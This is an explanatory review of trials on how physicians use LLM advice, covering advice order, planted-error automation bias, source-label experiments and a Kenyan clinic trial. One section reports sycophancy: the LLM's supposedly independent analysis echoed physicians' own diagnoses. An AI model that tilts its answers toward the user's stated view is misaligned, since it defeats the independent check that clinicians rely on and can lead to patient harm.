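The trial had two groups. The AI-first group scored 85% on average. The AI-second group averaged 75% on its first answers, with conventional references alone, and 82% after using the AI. The abstract presents the three scores side by side, which makes the trial look as if it had three groups.

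The rise from 75% to 82% is therefore a before-and-after comparison. Nobody reconsidered their answers without the LLM, and some answers would have improved on a second look anyway. In the 2013 PubMed experiment by McKibbon and colleagues, roughly a quarter of the corrections would probably have happened without a search. If the same were true here, a little of the 6.8-point gain would come from reconsideration rather than from the LLM.

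The gap between 85% and 75% is better evidence because it comes from comparing two separate, randomly assigned groups of physicians. However, the AI-second group knew they could revise their first answers, so they may have put less effort into them. Their 75% was close to the 74% scored by the conventional group in the 2024 trial, which suggests that they did not put in much less effort.

The researchers also assigned participants to groups by session, with up to five people in each, rather than individually. Their analysis accounted for differences between physicians but not between sessions, so the published intervals, such as 4.7 to 15 points for the AI-first gain, may be too narrow.

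#### Which order was better

The trial's main purpose was to compare the two orders. The AI-first group scored 3 points higher overall, but the difference could be due to chance (−1.7 to 7.6). The researchers had recruited only enough physicians to detect a difference of about 10 points.

The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which Everett and colleagues call the *clinically actionable* decisions. Everett's team suspects that an LLM is more persuasive when physicians read its answer before forming their own. If so, the higher score is not a sign of better judgement, because the LLM was usually right about these six cases and greater deference to it would have raised physicians' scores. The same deference would have lowered their scores on cases where the LLM was wrong.

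#### The cases that got worse

Because the AI-second group answered twice, this trial gives a direct view of what physicians did with the advice. Their score for the actionable decisions, out of 4 points, went up in 52 cases (36%) and down in 12 (8%), and in the rest it did not change. (The published counts add up to 147 cases, one more than this group completed.)

Of the twelve cases that scored lower, eleven lost one point and one lost two, for a total of 13 points. The 52 cases that improved gained 102 points, about eight times as many, and eight of those cases went from zero to full marks.

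In 61 cases the physician already had full marks and could not improve. Scores improved in about 60% of the remaining 85. The other 40% cannot all count as under-reliance, because the LLM's answer may have been no better in some of them. The twelve declines are also not necessarily harmful reversals as earlier experiments defined them, because a physician can lose a point by replacing a good test with a mediocre one while keeping the right diagnosis. Calculating RAIR and RSR would require recording whether the LLM was right in each case.

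Nearly all the physicians in both groups said afterwards that the LLM's recommendations had made them more confident in their list of diagnoses, and that may well include the physicians whose answers got worse.

#### An LLM that agrees with the physician

A second opinion is most useful when it is independent of the first. Everett's team instructed the LLM to analyse each case before considering what the physician had written, but the transcripts made them doubt that it did.

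The LLM's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the physician's original diagnoses in 48% of 29 cases from the AI-second group. The same three diagnoses appeared in only 3% of 29 analyses of the same cases from the AI-first group, where the LLM had not seen any physician's answer. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

This was an afterthought to the trial and used only two of the six cases, but the difference is large. Researchers call an LLM's tendency to agree with its user *sycophancy*. One likely cause is that companies train LLMs on ratings from people, who tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The LLM in this trial listed five diagnoses, so it could include the physician's three and two others without necessarily dropping a correct one to agree with the physician.

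An LLM's answer can shift toward the plan stated in the question, whereas the text of a reference page stays the same. A surgeon who types "I plan to give her the full dose of dabigatran, do you agree?" should therefore expect less of a check than one who describes the woman's kidney function and asks what to give.

The LLM also left out the comparison of the two opinions in 10% of AI-second cases, though this comparison was the point of the design. In one conversation, it described a patient with a temperature of 99.6 °F (37.6 °C) as having a fever, then corrected itself when the physician objected.

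#### The LLM's own score

Everett and colleagues give three scores for the LLM working alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results, and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The abstract seems to round the median, while the 87% is probably a mean, like the physicians' scores. If so, the AI-first group was about 2 points behind the LLM, not the 5 the abstract implies. Either way, the LLM's lead over the physicians who used it was based on 30 answers and was not significant.

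### Why did GPT-4 do better without a physician?

These trials differ in how much physicians benefited from an LLM that outperformed them. The last column of the table shows the physicians' gain as a percentage of the LLM's lead over physicians using conventional references. This percentage would be 0% if physicians ignored the LLM and 100% if they copied it.

| Trial | Model | Conventional references only | Physicians with the LLM | LLM alone | Share of the LLM's lead gained |
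|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (diagnosis) | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 13% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 (management) | GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 89% |
| Qazi and colleagues (diagnosis) | GPT-4o | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first (diagnosis) | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second (diagnosis) | GPT-4 with special instructions | 75% | 82% | 87% | 57% |

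The shares are rough because each is one uncertain number divided by another. They use adjusted differences where the trials report them. Goh's 2024 trial stands out clearly enough to need an explanation, but *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that the usual explanations are untested hypotheses. The later trials make some of these explanations more plausible than others.

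Goh's team favoured poor prompting as the explanation. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it the whole case, every question on the answer sheet and a prompt they had refined over several attempts. Physicians could type whatever they liked. If a physician asked only what causes a lacy rash, she would get a general list that didn't reflect the patient's blood tests.

Everett's trial supports this explanation. Physicians had to paste in the full case, and the researchers supplied the instructions. The gap nearly closed, even though the LLM alone scored about the same as in 2024. In the AI-second group, 14 of the 43 physicians typed nothing beyond the required text, yet all 14 changed something in their answers, so they did not need to be good at prompting to use the advice.

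Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement, but their physicians also had more experience with generative AI. About 39% used it at least weekly, compared with 16% in the 2024 trial. Experience may have helped in 2024 too. GPT-4 raised scores by 5 points among physicians who used it more than monthly and not at all among the others, though both estimates are very uncertain. The new chatbot also criticised physicians' diagnoses, so the trial cannot separate the effect of better prompts from the effect of that criticism.

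The 2025 management trial is evidence against prompting as a general explanation for why physicians using a model score lower than the model alone. Its physicians used the same model at about the same time with only basic training, yet they matched the score GPT-4 got on its own. The physicians in Qazi's study did not match GPT-4o's score despite 20 hours of training.

**Disbelief** means that physicians read the LLM's right answer but kept their own. The saved conversations from the 2024 trial could show how often GPT-4 named the right diagnosis to a physician who then chose another, but Goh and colleagues report only that every physician with an available transcript had used the chatbot. In Everett's trial, physicians who had already committed to an answer gained less from the LLM than those who had not. Disbelief could explain this, but so could the LLM's drift toward the physicians' answers,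 which left them with less new advice to accept.

**Scoring that favours full written answers** could have widened the gap without any difference in medical judgement. Of the 19 points in the marking scheme, three are for plausible diagnoses, twelve for findings that support or oppose them, two for the final diagnosis and two for next steps. An LLM completes every part in seconds. A physician with about nine minutes per case may know why a diagnosis fits but write down only one reason. She might then score several points lower than GPT-4 while treating the patient just as well.

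The same scoring scheme could hide a real benefit. If GPT-4 had led a physician from a wrong final diagnosis to the right one, her score would have risen by only 2 points out of 19. The odds ratio of 1.9 for a plausible diagnosis is compatible with such a benefit but doesn't establish it.

The later trials give some indication of how much the scoring matters. In the management trial, adjusting for response length removed more than 40% of GPT-4's benefit. In Everett's trial, however, nearly half of the AI-second group's improvement came from the final diagnosis and next steps, where writing at length earns little. These decisions account for four of the test's 19 points. The group gained 14.9 points out of 100 on them and 6.8 on the whole test, which is about 0.6 of a total gain of 1.3 points on the 19-point scale.

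Of the three explanations, prompting has the most support, if it includes whether the LLM is given the whole case. Scoring probably exaggerated GPT-4's lead over physicians in the 2024 trial but is unlikely to explain all of it. Nobody has yet shown how much disbelief contributed. Chance may also have contributed, because GPT-4's true lead could have been small.

### Trials with newer tools

In the newest randomised comparison, the 2026 NOHARM trial by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 improved physicians' plans, but many AI systems alone still scored higher than physicians using GPT-5.4. AMBOSS, whose own tool did well in the benchmark, says that physicians in the trial often ignored valuable recommendations and would have improved further had they applied them. That would support the explanation that physicians don't believe the AI's advice, but AMBOSS benefits if hospitals conclude that physicians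 should listen to AI more. OpenEvidence points out that the NOHARM studies are not peer-reviewed.

The result shows that the benefit persisted as models improved. It also suggests that better models alone do not close the gap, since GPT-5.4 is several generations newer than the GPT-4 used in Goh's trials.

None of these trials shows whether physicians should choose a general chatbot or a tool that retrieves medical literature. Montefiore, a hospital system in New York, set out to compare the two in *Physician Response Evaluation With Contextual Insights vs. Standard Engines*, or PRECISE (registration number NCT07037940). Internal medicine physicians solve cases taken from real patients with either OpenEvidence or ChatGPT in a single 90-minute session. Six raters who do not know which tool a physician used score the answers from 0 to 100%, and the researchers also record time and confidence,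 according to Syfrah, a site that copies trial registrations.

The trial planned to enrol 56 participants, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva, but it ended in December 2025 with 27. iatroX, a clinical AI vendor, said in a post that the results were still being processed, and none seem to have appeared since.

PRECISE's results, when they appear, will need careful reading. Before recruiting for its diagnostic trial, Goh's team calculated that it needed 50 physicians to reliably detect a difference of 8 points. A trial with 27 physicians and similar cases could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be weak evidence that the tools are equally good. PRECISE also has no group using conventional references alone, so it could show that OpenEvidence helps physicians more than ChatGPT does, but not that either helps more than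 UpToDate.

A much larger trial has also finished but has no published results. It assigned 249 physicians in three countries to work with or without GPT-4o on cases that run from the first complaint through history, examination and tests to medication and follow-up. The trial ended in January 2025, but its researchers did not register it until a year later (Syfrah, 2026). Registration normally commits researchers to a main measure before anyone has seen the data, so readers will have less assurance that this team did not choose its measure afterwards.

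## Is wrong advice from an LLM followed more readily than wrong advice from elsewhere?

Physicians in the trials above usually benefited from deferring to the LLM, because it was right more often than they were. Qazi's group at LUMS planted mistakes in an LLM's advice and found that physicians who received them did clearly worse than those who did not. This result doesn't show whether an LLM's mistakes mislead physicians more than a colleague's or a textbook's. To find out, researchers have labeled the same advice as coming from an AI or from a human, with mixed results. Nobody seems to have done the same with an LLM and a medical reference.

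### A trial with planted errors

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi's team recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on LLM capabilities, prompting and critical evaluation of LLM output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult a GPT-4o recommendation, conventional references, or both for each one. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations containing deliberate errors for three of the six vignettes.

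The protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, called for errors that were subtle but clinically significant, and that a trained physician should be able to spot. In an invented example, a recommendation might list a heart attack as the most likely diagnosis for a patient whose chest pain comes from a tear in the aorta, without mentioning the difference in blood pressure between her arms that points to the tear.

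Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those given advice with planted errors, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Those given unaltered advice listed the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the errors, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

These averages understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three vignettes with unaltered recommendations, the second group's share of correct first diagnoses must have been about 29 points lower on the other three. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, the drop among those who read a flawed recommendation was closer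 to 40 points.

The course evidently did not fully protect physicians against wrong LLM advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) have since tested whether warning signals reduce the harm from wrong advice, in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

### Harm, or help that never came?

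Qazi's team compared physicians who received LLM advice containing planted errors with physicians who received error-free advice from the same LLM. The team concludes that wrong recommendations worsen physicians' diagnoses by inducing automation bias. Because no group worked without AI, the difference between the groups combines the harm done by the errors with the help that correct recommendations would have given. The trial also had no group that received the same errors from a reference or a colleague.

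The same team's earlier trial suggests that missing help could account for much of the gap. In that trial, physicians with similar training averaged only 42.6% with conventional references alone. The physicians with planted errors scored 73.3% overall, and would have averaged about 62% on the three flawed vignettes if those were no harder than the others. The trials involved different physicians and may have used different cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that flawed advice was better than none.

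The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice reduced accuracy below their unaided level. According to the review, correct advice made a right decision ten times as probable, but the original figure is presumably an odds ratio, because no probability above 10% can rise tenfold. Goddard and colleagues' pooled estimate of the harm from older decision support also came from comparisons with unaided clinicians.

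### Wrong advice from people

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection in a reply to the trial. They argue that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source, so a drop in accuracy after wrong advice from an LLM is not evidence of an effect specific to LLMs.

Experiments with human sources give them a good deal of support. In *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis*, Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues (2021) had 44 hospital physicians assess a mannequin that breathes, has a pulse and answers questions through a speaker. The simulated patient was having a heart attack. When asked why he had come, he said his family doctor had sent him to hospital. He told some physicians only that the doctor had called it an emergency, and told others that the doctor had diagnosed a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

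Of the 21 physicians who heard no diagnosis, 20 recognised the heart attack. Of the 23 who heard the wrong one, only 15 did, although they had an extra minute, and six of the other eight chose the embolism. The difference was larger among medical students: 92% of those who heard no diagnosis recognised the heart attack, compared with 27% of those who heard the wrong one. A third group of students heard the correct diagnosis and reached 94%, barely more than those who heard none, so at least among the students, the drop came from hearing the wrong diagnosis rather than from not hearing the correct one.

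The physicians' 30-point drop is close to the 29 points estimated above for Qazi's flawed vignettes. The match is partly luck, since Meyer and colleagues used a single scenario and stopped the physicians' part early because the difference was already large, which tends to exaggerate an effect. Still, a passing remark attributed to a family doctor lowered scores about as much as a written recommendation from GPT-4o. The danger to a real patient would have been smaller than the scores suggest, since 21 of the 23 misinformed physicians either made the right diagnosis or ordered an electrocardiogram, which would probably have exposed the mistake.

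But wrong suggestions from people do not always mislead. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question impact diagnostic reasoning*, Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), including Zwaan, gave Dutch medical interns six invented referral letters. Two letters contained no diagnosis, two a correct one and two a plausible wrong one, such as appendicitis for a twisted ovary. The 39 interns in the main analysis scored 0.46 out of 1 without a suggestion, 0.57 with a correct one and 0.51 with a wrong one, differences that chance could easily explain. Suggestions, right or wrong, did reduce the average number of diagnoses they considered from 1.85 to about 1.5.

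The interns gained no reliable benefit from correct suggestions either, so they may have given the letters little weight. Each intern saw only two cases of each kind, so the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect. The experiment is still evidence against the broadest version of the objection, that a wrong suggestion from any source should do harm.

Physicians also accept many wrong suggestions from unnamed sources. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them* (Van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues, 2012), 38 internal medicine residents read eight written cases, each headed by a suggested diagnosis with no named author. They had 75 seconds to agree or disagree. They accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions and, according to the scores in the paper, about 41% of the wrong ones. (The paper's discussion gives 52%, which does not fit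 those scores.) Residents who first saw four correct suggestions in a row accepted no more of the wrong ones afterwards, contrary to what the researchers had expected.

Physicians in Qazi's trial followed wrong automated advice, but the trial cannot show that they followed it because it was automated. The reason makes no difference to the patient, but it matters to a hospital deciding what to restrict. If wrong information is equally misleading from any source, the hospital should prefer whichever source is more often right. If LLMs are unusually persuasive, the hospital has a reason to be more careful with an LLM than with a reference that is wrong just as often.

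Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu also offer a scheme for when a physician should defer to an AI, scrutinise it or collaborate with it. The scheme makes sense when physicians know in advance what the LLM does well. The physicians in Qazi's study did not know this. The same LLM gave them sound advice on three cases and unsound advice on three others, and they could tell the two apart only by the content, so they would have had to scrutinise all six. The scheme may work better for an LLM's natural errors than for planted ones, since natural errors may follow patterns that physicians can learn.

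### The same advice under two names

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested the objection directly in *Do as AI say*, holding the advice constant and changing only its supposed author. The study included 265 physicians in the United States and Canada, of whom 138 were radiologists and 127 worked in internal or emergency medicine, where doctors often read chest X-rays but have less training in this than radiologists.

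Each physician reviewed eight chest X-rays online, each with a short history, a list of findings and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all of the advice, but the researchers told some physicians that it came from "CHEST-AI", a deep-learning model, and the others that it came from Dr S. Johnson, an experienced radiologist. They described both as performing as well as experts in the field. For each physician, the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases, chosen at random.

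Physicians rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7 for qualities such as usefulness and trustworthiness, then accepted the diagnosis or proposed another. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published results.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency medicine |
|---|---|---|
| How much lower they rated "AI" advice than "human" advice | 0.53 points (p = 0.001) | 0.22 points (p = 0.165) |
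| Accepted both wrong diagnoses | 27.5% | 41.7% |
| Rejected both wrong diagnoses | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| Share of wrong diagnoses they accepted | about 50% | about 62% |
| Share of correct diagnoses they accepted | about 90% | about 75% |

Radiologists thought less of the advice when they believed an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as readily. Someone who looked only at their questionnaire answers would have thought they were well protected against a faulty AI. The label had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy for radiologists (p = 0.183) or the other physicians (p = 0.081), and there was no clear evidence that the label mattered more when the advice was wrong (p = 0.394 and 0.105, respectively).

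The lack of a significant effect does not rule out a moderate one. Among the internal and emergency physicians, the 95% interval for the label's effect on the odds of a correct diagnosis runs from roughly no change to almost double. Each physician also saw only two wrong suggestions, so the estimate for wrong advice, which matters most here, rests on about 530 answers split between two labels.

Expertise made a bigger difference than the label. Radiologists accepted more of the correct diagnoses and fewer of the wrong ones than the other physicians, who accepted 75% of the correct ones and 62% of the wrong ones and so had limited ability to tell them apart. Some of the accepted mistakes would have happened anyway, because some cases involved areas where doctors often miss disease, such as behind the heart. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how many.

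*Augmentation or erosion* describes a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Twenty-seven radiologists graded how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. With correct suggestions, radiologists at every level of experience graded about 80% of mammograms correctly. With wrong ones, inexperienced radiologists graded 19.8% correctly and very experienced radiologists 45.5%. Experience therefore gave some protection against wrong suggestions, but the experiment had no human adviser for comparison, so it can't show whether the supposed AI was especially persuasive.

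#### Where the label did matter

Other experiments give some reason to think physicians follow an AI more than a person. In Bruun and colleagues' experiment, palliative care clinicians gave survival estimates more weight when the estimates were attributed to an algorithm rather than a colleague. This result may be compatible with Gaube's. Bruun's study recorded percentages, which can show small shifts, while Gaube's physicians had to accept or reject a diagnosis, so a slightly stronger influence from one label would have shown up only when it changed someone's decision.

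In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive care doctors used a computer to prescribe doses of two drugs for a series of patients. They had no help with some patients, but with others they saw either the doses that other doctors had prescribed or an AI's suggestion. The AI's suggestions had a statistically significant effect on the doses they prescribed, while the other doctors' doses did not. That isn't enough to show that the AI was more influential, because two effects of nearly the same size can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. A single recommended dose may also be easier to follow than a record of what several colleagues did.

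Physicians' opinions of AI advice also vary across studies. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians rated advice labeled as AI higher than the same advice attributed to a radiologist, whereas Gaube's radiologists rated it lower. All of the advice in that experiment was correct, so it did not test who would follow wrong advice.

Of these experiments, only Gaube's varied both the label and whether the advice was right. It predates ChatGPT, and its advice consisted of brief findings on an image. A chatbot's wrong answer may run to several well-argued paragraphs, so the experiment provides little evidence of how persuasive such an answer would be.

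### Holding to an AI against the evidence

In ordinary practice, physicians who miss bad advice at first may notice it later from how their patients do. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran experiments to test whether physicians would.

Physicians recruited online treated 60 fictitious patients, one after another, for an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The classification was worthless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

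In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
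|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share given the drug | 89% | 56% |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Experiment 2: share given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

Physicians acted on the false labels and still believed them after 60 patients. In the first experiment, the labels would have led to deaths if the disease had been fatal. Physicians withheld a useful drug more often from the "less sensitive" half of patients, so the average physician missed about five more recoveries in that half than in the other.

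The physicians' choices made the mistake harder to notice. Someone who treats 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients leaves only three untreated, too few to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. The ratings for this group, 69.5 and 67.6, are also close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may have reported how often patients got better on the drug without subtracting those who would have got better anyway. That would explain why they overrated a useless drug, but not why they rated it lower for one group than for the other.

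In the first experiment, neither the physicians' attitudes to AI nor their opinions of this AI's reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. Physicians in the second experiment were not asked about either.

These experiments do not show whether physicians followed the wrong labels because they came from AI, since nobody received the same labels from a hospital committee or a guideline. In an earlier version with members of the public, Vinas and colleagues had not described the classification as AI-based, and participants made the same mistakes. The effect can therefore occur without attributing the labels to AI. Only a test that presents them to physicians both as AI-based and as coming from another source could show whether the AI attribution makes the effect stronger.

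Vinas and colleagues also concede that deferring may have been sensible. The disease was invented, so the physicians had no medical knowledge to check the classification against, and they are trained to follow established systems unless they have a strong reason not to. The instructions did not say whether the AI had been validated, so the physicians probably assumed it had. This defence is weaker for the last patients than for the first few, because by then the recoveries had given the physicians some reason to doubt the labels, even if each physician had seen too few untreated patients to be sure.

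### What happens with an actual chatbot

None of the label experiments used a chatbot. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students did use one. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses in a case, consulted the chatbot and ranked them again. Sixty-five students (35%) improved and 26 (14%) got worse.

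That is about two and a half improvements for each decline. In McKibbon and colleagues' 2013 experiment, physicians who searched PubMed corrected about two wrong answers for each right answer they gave up. The tasks and scoring differ too much to rank the sources, but the chatbot's ratio was not obviously worse.

Students who started with low scores gained the most. Some of this was bound to happen, since students with nearly full marks had little room to improve and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt. No group reconsidered the case alone or with a textbook, so we cannot tell from this exercise how much of the change came from the chatbot.

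Hayden and colleagues see signs of automation bias in the students' answers to another question, about how much the AI had influenced them. Students whose rankings changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than those whose rankings did not. The researchers infer that students could not reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful. But a student who had just moved a wrong diagnosis to the top could truthfully say the AI had influenced them a lot. To test whether students could tell the difference, the researchers would have had to ask whether the AI had helped.

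Qualified physicians resisted wrong advice better in a larger study by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care physicians, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning in plain language. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead author's department, the physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong diagnosis. Medical students deferred to its mistakes noticeably more.

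This seems at odds with Qazi's trial, in which trained physicians did much worse with wrong advice. Part of the difference may be that Qazi's physicians were compared with colleagues who had correct advice, which is a higher standard than unchanged performance. The order of events may also explain some of it. Physicians in Xu's study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, and Qazi's physicians could read GPT-4o's recommendation before committing to an answer.

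### An LLM against a reference

No published study appears to have compared how physicians respond to the same wrong advice when it is attributed to an LLM and when it is attributed to a guideline, a textbook or UpToDate. Similarly, *Augmentation or erosion*, a review published in October 2026, describes it as plausible that the fluent, assured language of generative models makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it identified had tested this directly.

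The experiments with human advisers are a poor substitute, because physicians treat references differently from colleagues. Most of the German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed checked the LLM against a guideline or other trusted reference. For them, a wrong dose in the guideline could be more dangerous than one from the LLM, because checking might catch the LLM's error, but they would have nothing further to check the guideline against.

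Other differences would tend to make an LLM's mistakes more persuasive. Suppose a surgeon consults either a reference page or a chatbot, and it wrongly allows a full dose of dabigatran for a patient with low creatinine clearance. With the page, the surgeon still has to decide whether the advice fits his patient, which gives him a chance to think about her kidney function. The chatbot's answer already applies the advice to her, and may add reassuring remarks about her age and stroke risk. An experiment that presented identical text as coming from either source would remove this difference, and with it one of the likelier reasons for an LLM's mistakes to be more persuasive.

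The timing of advice also differs. Gaube and colleagues point out that physicians typically ask a colleague for advice after reviewing the case themselves, and can then discuss it with that colleague. An automated system may offer its answer at the start, before the physician has formed an opinion. If Xu's finding about order applies more widely, the same wrong diagnosis would mislead her more often when it comes from an LLM as soon as she opens the record than when it comes from a colleague she calls an hour later, even if she trusts both equally.

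## How often do physicians disregard good advice from an LLM?

The experiments with planted errors made wrong advice more common than it usually is. When most of an LLM's advice is sound, clinicians have more chances to ignore good advice than to follow bad advice. The most detailed record of how clinicians respond to good advice in real consultations comes from Kenya, where they ignored about a fifth of an LLM's sound urgent warnings and only partly followed most of the rest. These clinicians were not physicians, however, and had not asked for the warnings. In another trial, American physicians could ask an LLM their own questions about written cases, but many either did not consult it or left some of its good suggestions out of their plans.

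### A trial in sixteen Kenyan clinics

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool called AI Consult at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics belong to Penda Health, a private network, and patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in clinical medicine instead of a medical degree. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to use AI Consult and 51 to use the same electronic record without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

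AI Consult runs in the background. When an officer moves on from one part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the tool sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Red marks a critical concern, such as an antibiotic the patient does not need, and comes with a reason and a suggested action. The officer can accept the suggestion, change it or ignore it.

The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or an inappropriate prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days, and physicians who did not know the patients' groups decided which cases counted as failures.

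Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. Yet after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An invented example with two clinics shows how the raw rates and the adjusted ratio can point in opposite directions:

| | Failures at clinic A | Failures at clinic B | Both clinics |
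|---|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |
| Without the tool | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The tool reduces failures by a fifth at each clinic. Patients who had the tool still did worse overall, because most of them attended clinic B, where failures are more common with or without it.

Something similar probably happened in Kenya. The researchers randomised officers, not patients, and the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At one clinic, officers with AI Consult saw 1,088 of the trial's patients and officers without it saw 401. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. Confirming that this imbalance caused the reversal would require the failure rates at each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this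 is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

Even the adjusted result is uncertain. It is compatible with 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients and with one more.

#### Better notes, similar outcomes

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also graded the notes from 2,000 visits. Officers with AI Consult were more likely to get a better rating for their diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36) and their treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34). But officers could copy the LLM's suggestions into the record, so the notes may have improved more than the care. The trial found no clear change in several of the officers' actions, such as prescribing antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure, but it included few such patients.

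Better decisions might not have changed outcomes much. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment. The trial was also only large enough to reliably detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%.

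Some officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before, because an earlier study of the tool at the same clinics ended four days before the trial began. Anything they had learned from using it would have narrowed the gap between the groups. Finally, the tool could not help a patient if the officer ignored it.

### What the officers did with red alerts

The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts in detail. It rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of them and mostly safe and appropriate in 42.4%, a total of 91.8%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

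These totals do not separate good advice ignored from bad advice followed. The counts in the trial's flow chart do:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 | 130 (26%) | 234 (47%) | 130 (26%) |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 | 50 (12%) | 298 (70%) | 76 (18%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
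| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers completely ignored 206 good alerts and followed 25 bad ones at least in part, so under-reliance was about eight times as common as over-reliance, mainly because the LLM gave so little bad advice. Officers fully followed bad advice about as often as good advice (21% and 20%), but they rejected bad advice outright more often (40% against 22%). This suggests some ability to recognise bad advice, though 42 bad alerts are too few to measure that ability well.

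The 71.6% figure makes the officers look worse than the table does, because in 487 of the 716 decisions that the panel considered unjustified, the officer partly followed the advice. Suppose an alert about a feverish child recommends a malaria test, no antibiotic, and telling the mother when to come back. An officer who orders the test and gives no antibiotic, but does not record telling the mother when to return, has presumably followed the advice only in part, though the child may have had the treatment that mattered. Agweyu and colleagues do not report what officers typically left out.

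The officers' rate of under-reliance was 22% if partly following good advice counts as following it, and 80% if only following it in full counts. If every good alert had pointed to a real mistake, relative AI reliance (the share of such mistakes that the clinician corrects) would be between 20% and 78%.

Even the lower estimate of under-reliance may not apply to physicians. They have more training than clinical officers, so they might be better at judging an alert or more inclined to trust themselves over it. The alerts also resembled traditional drug warnings in being unrequested, and physicians override between 49% and 96% of those warnings. The officers dismissed a much smaller share of the LLM's red alerts, but a panel identified those dismissals by reading the notes, whereas drug-warning overrides are counted from clicks on an override button.

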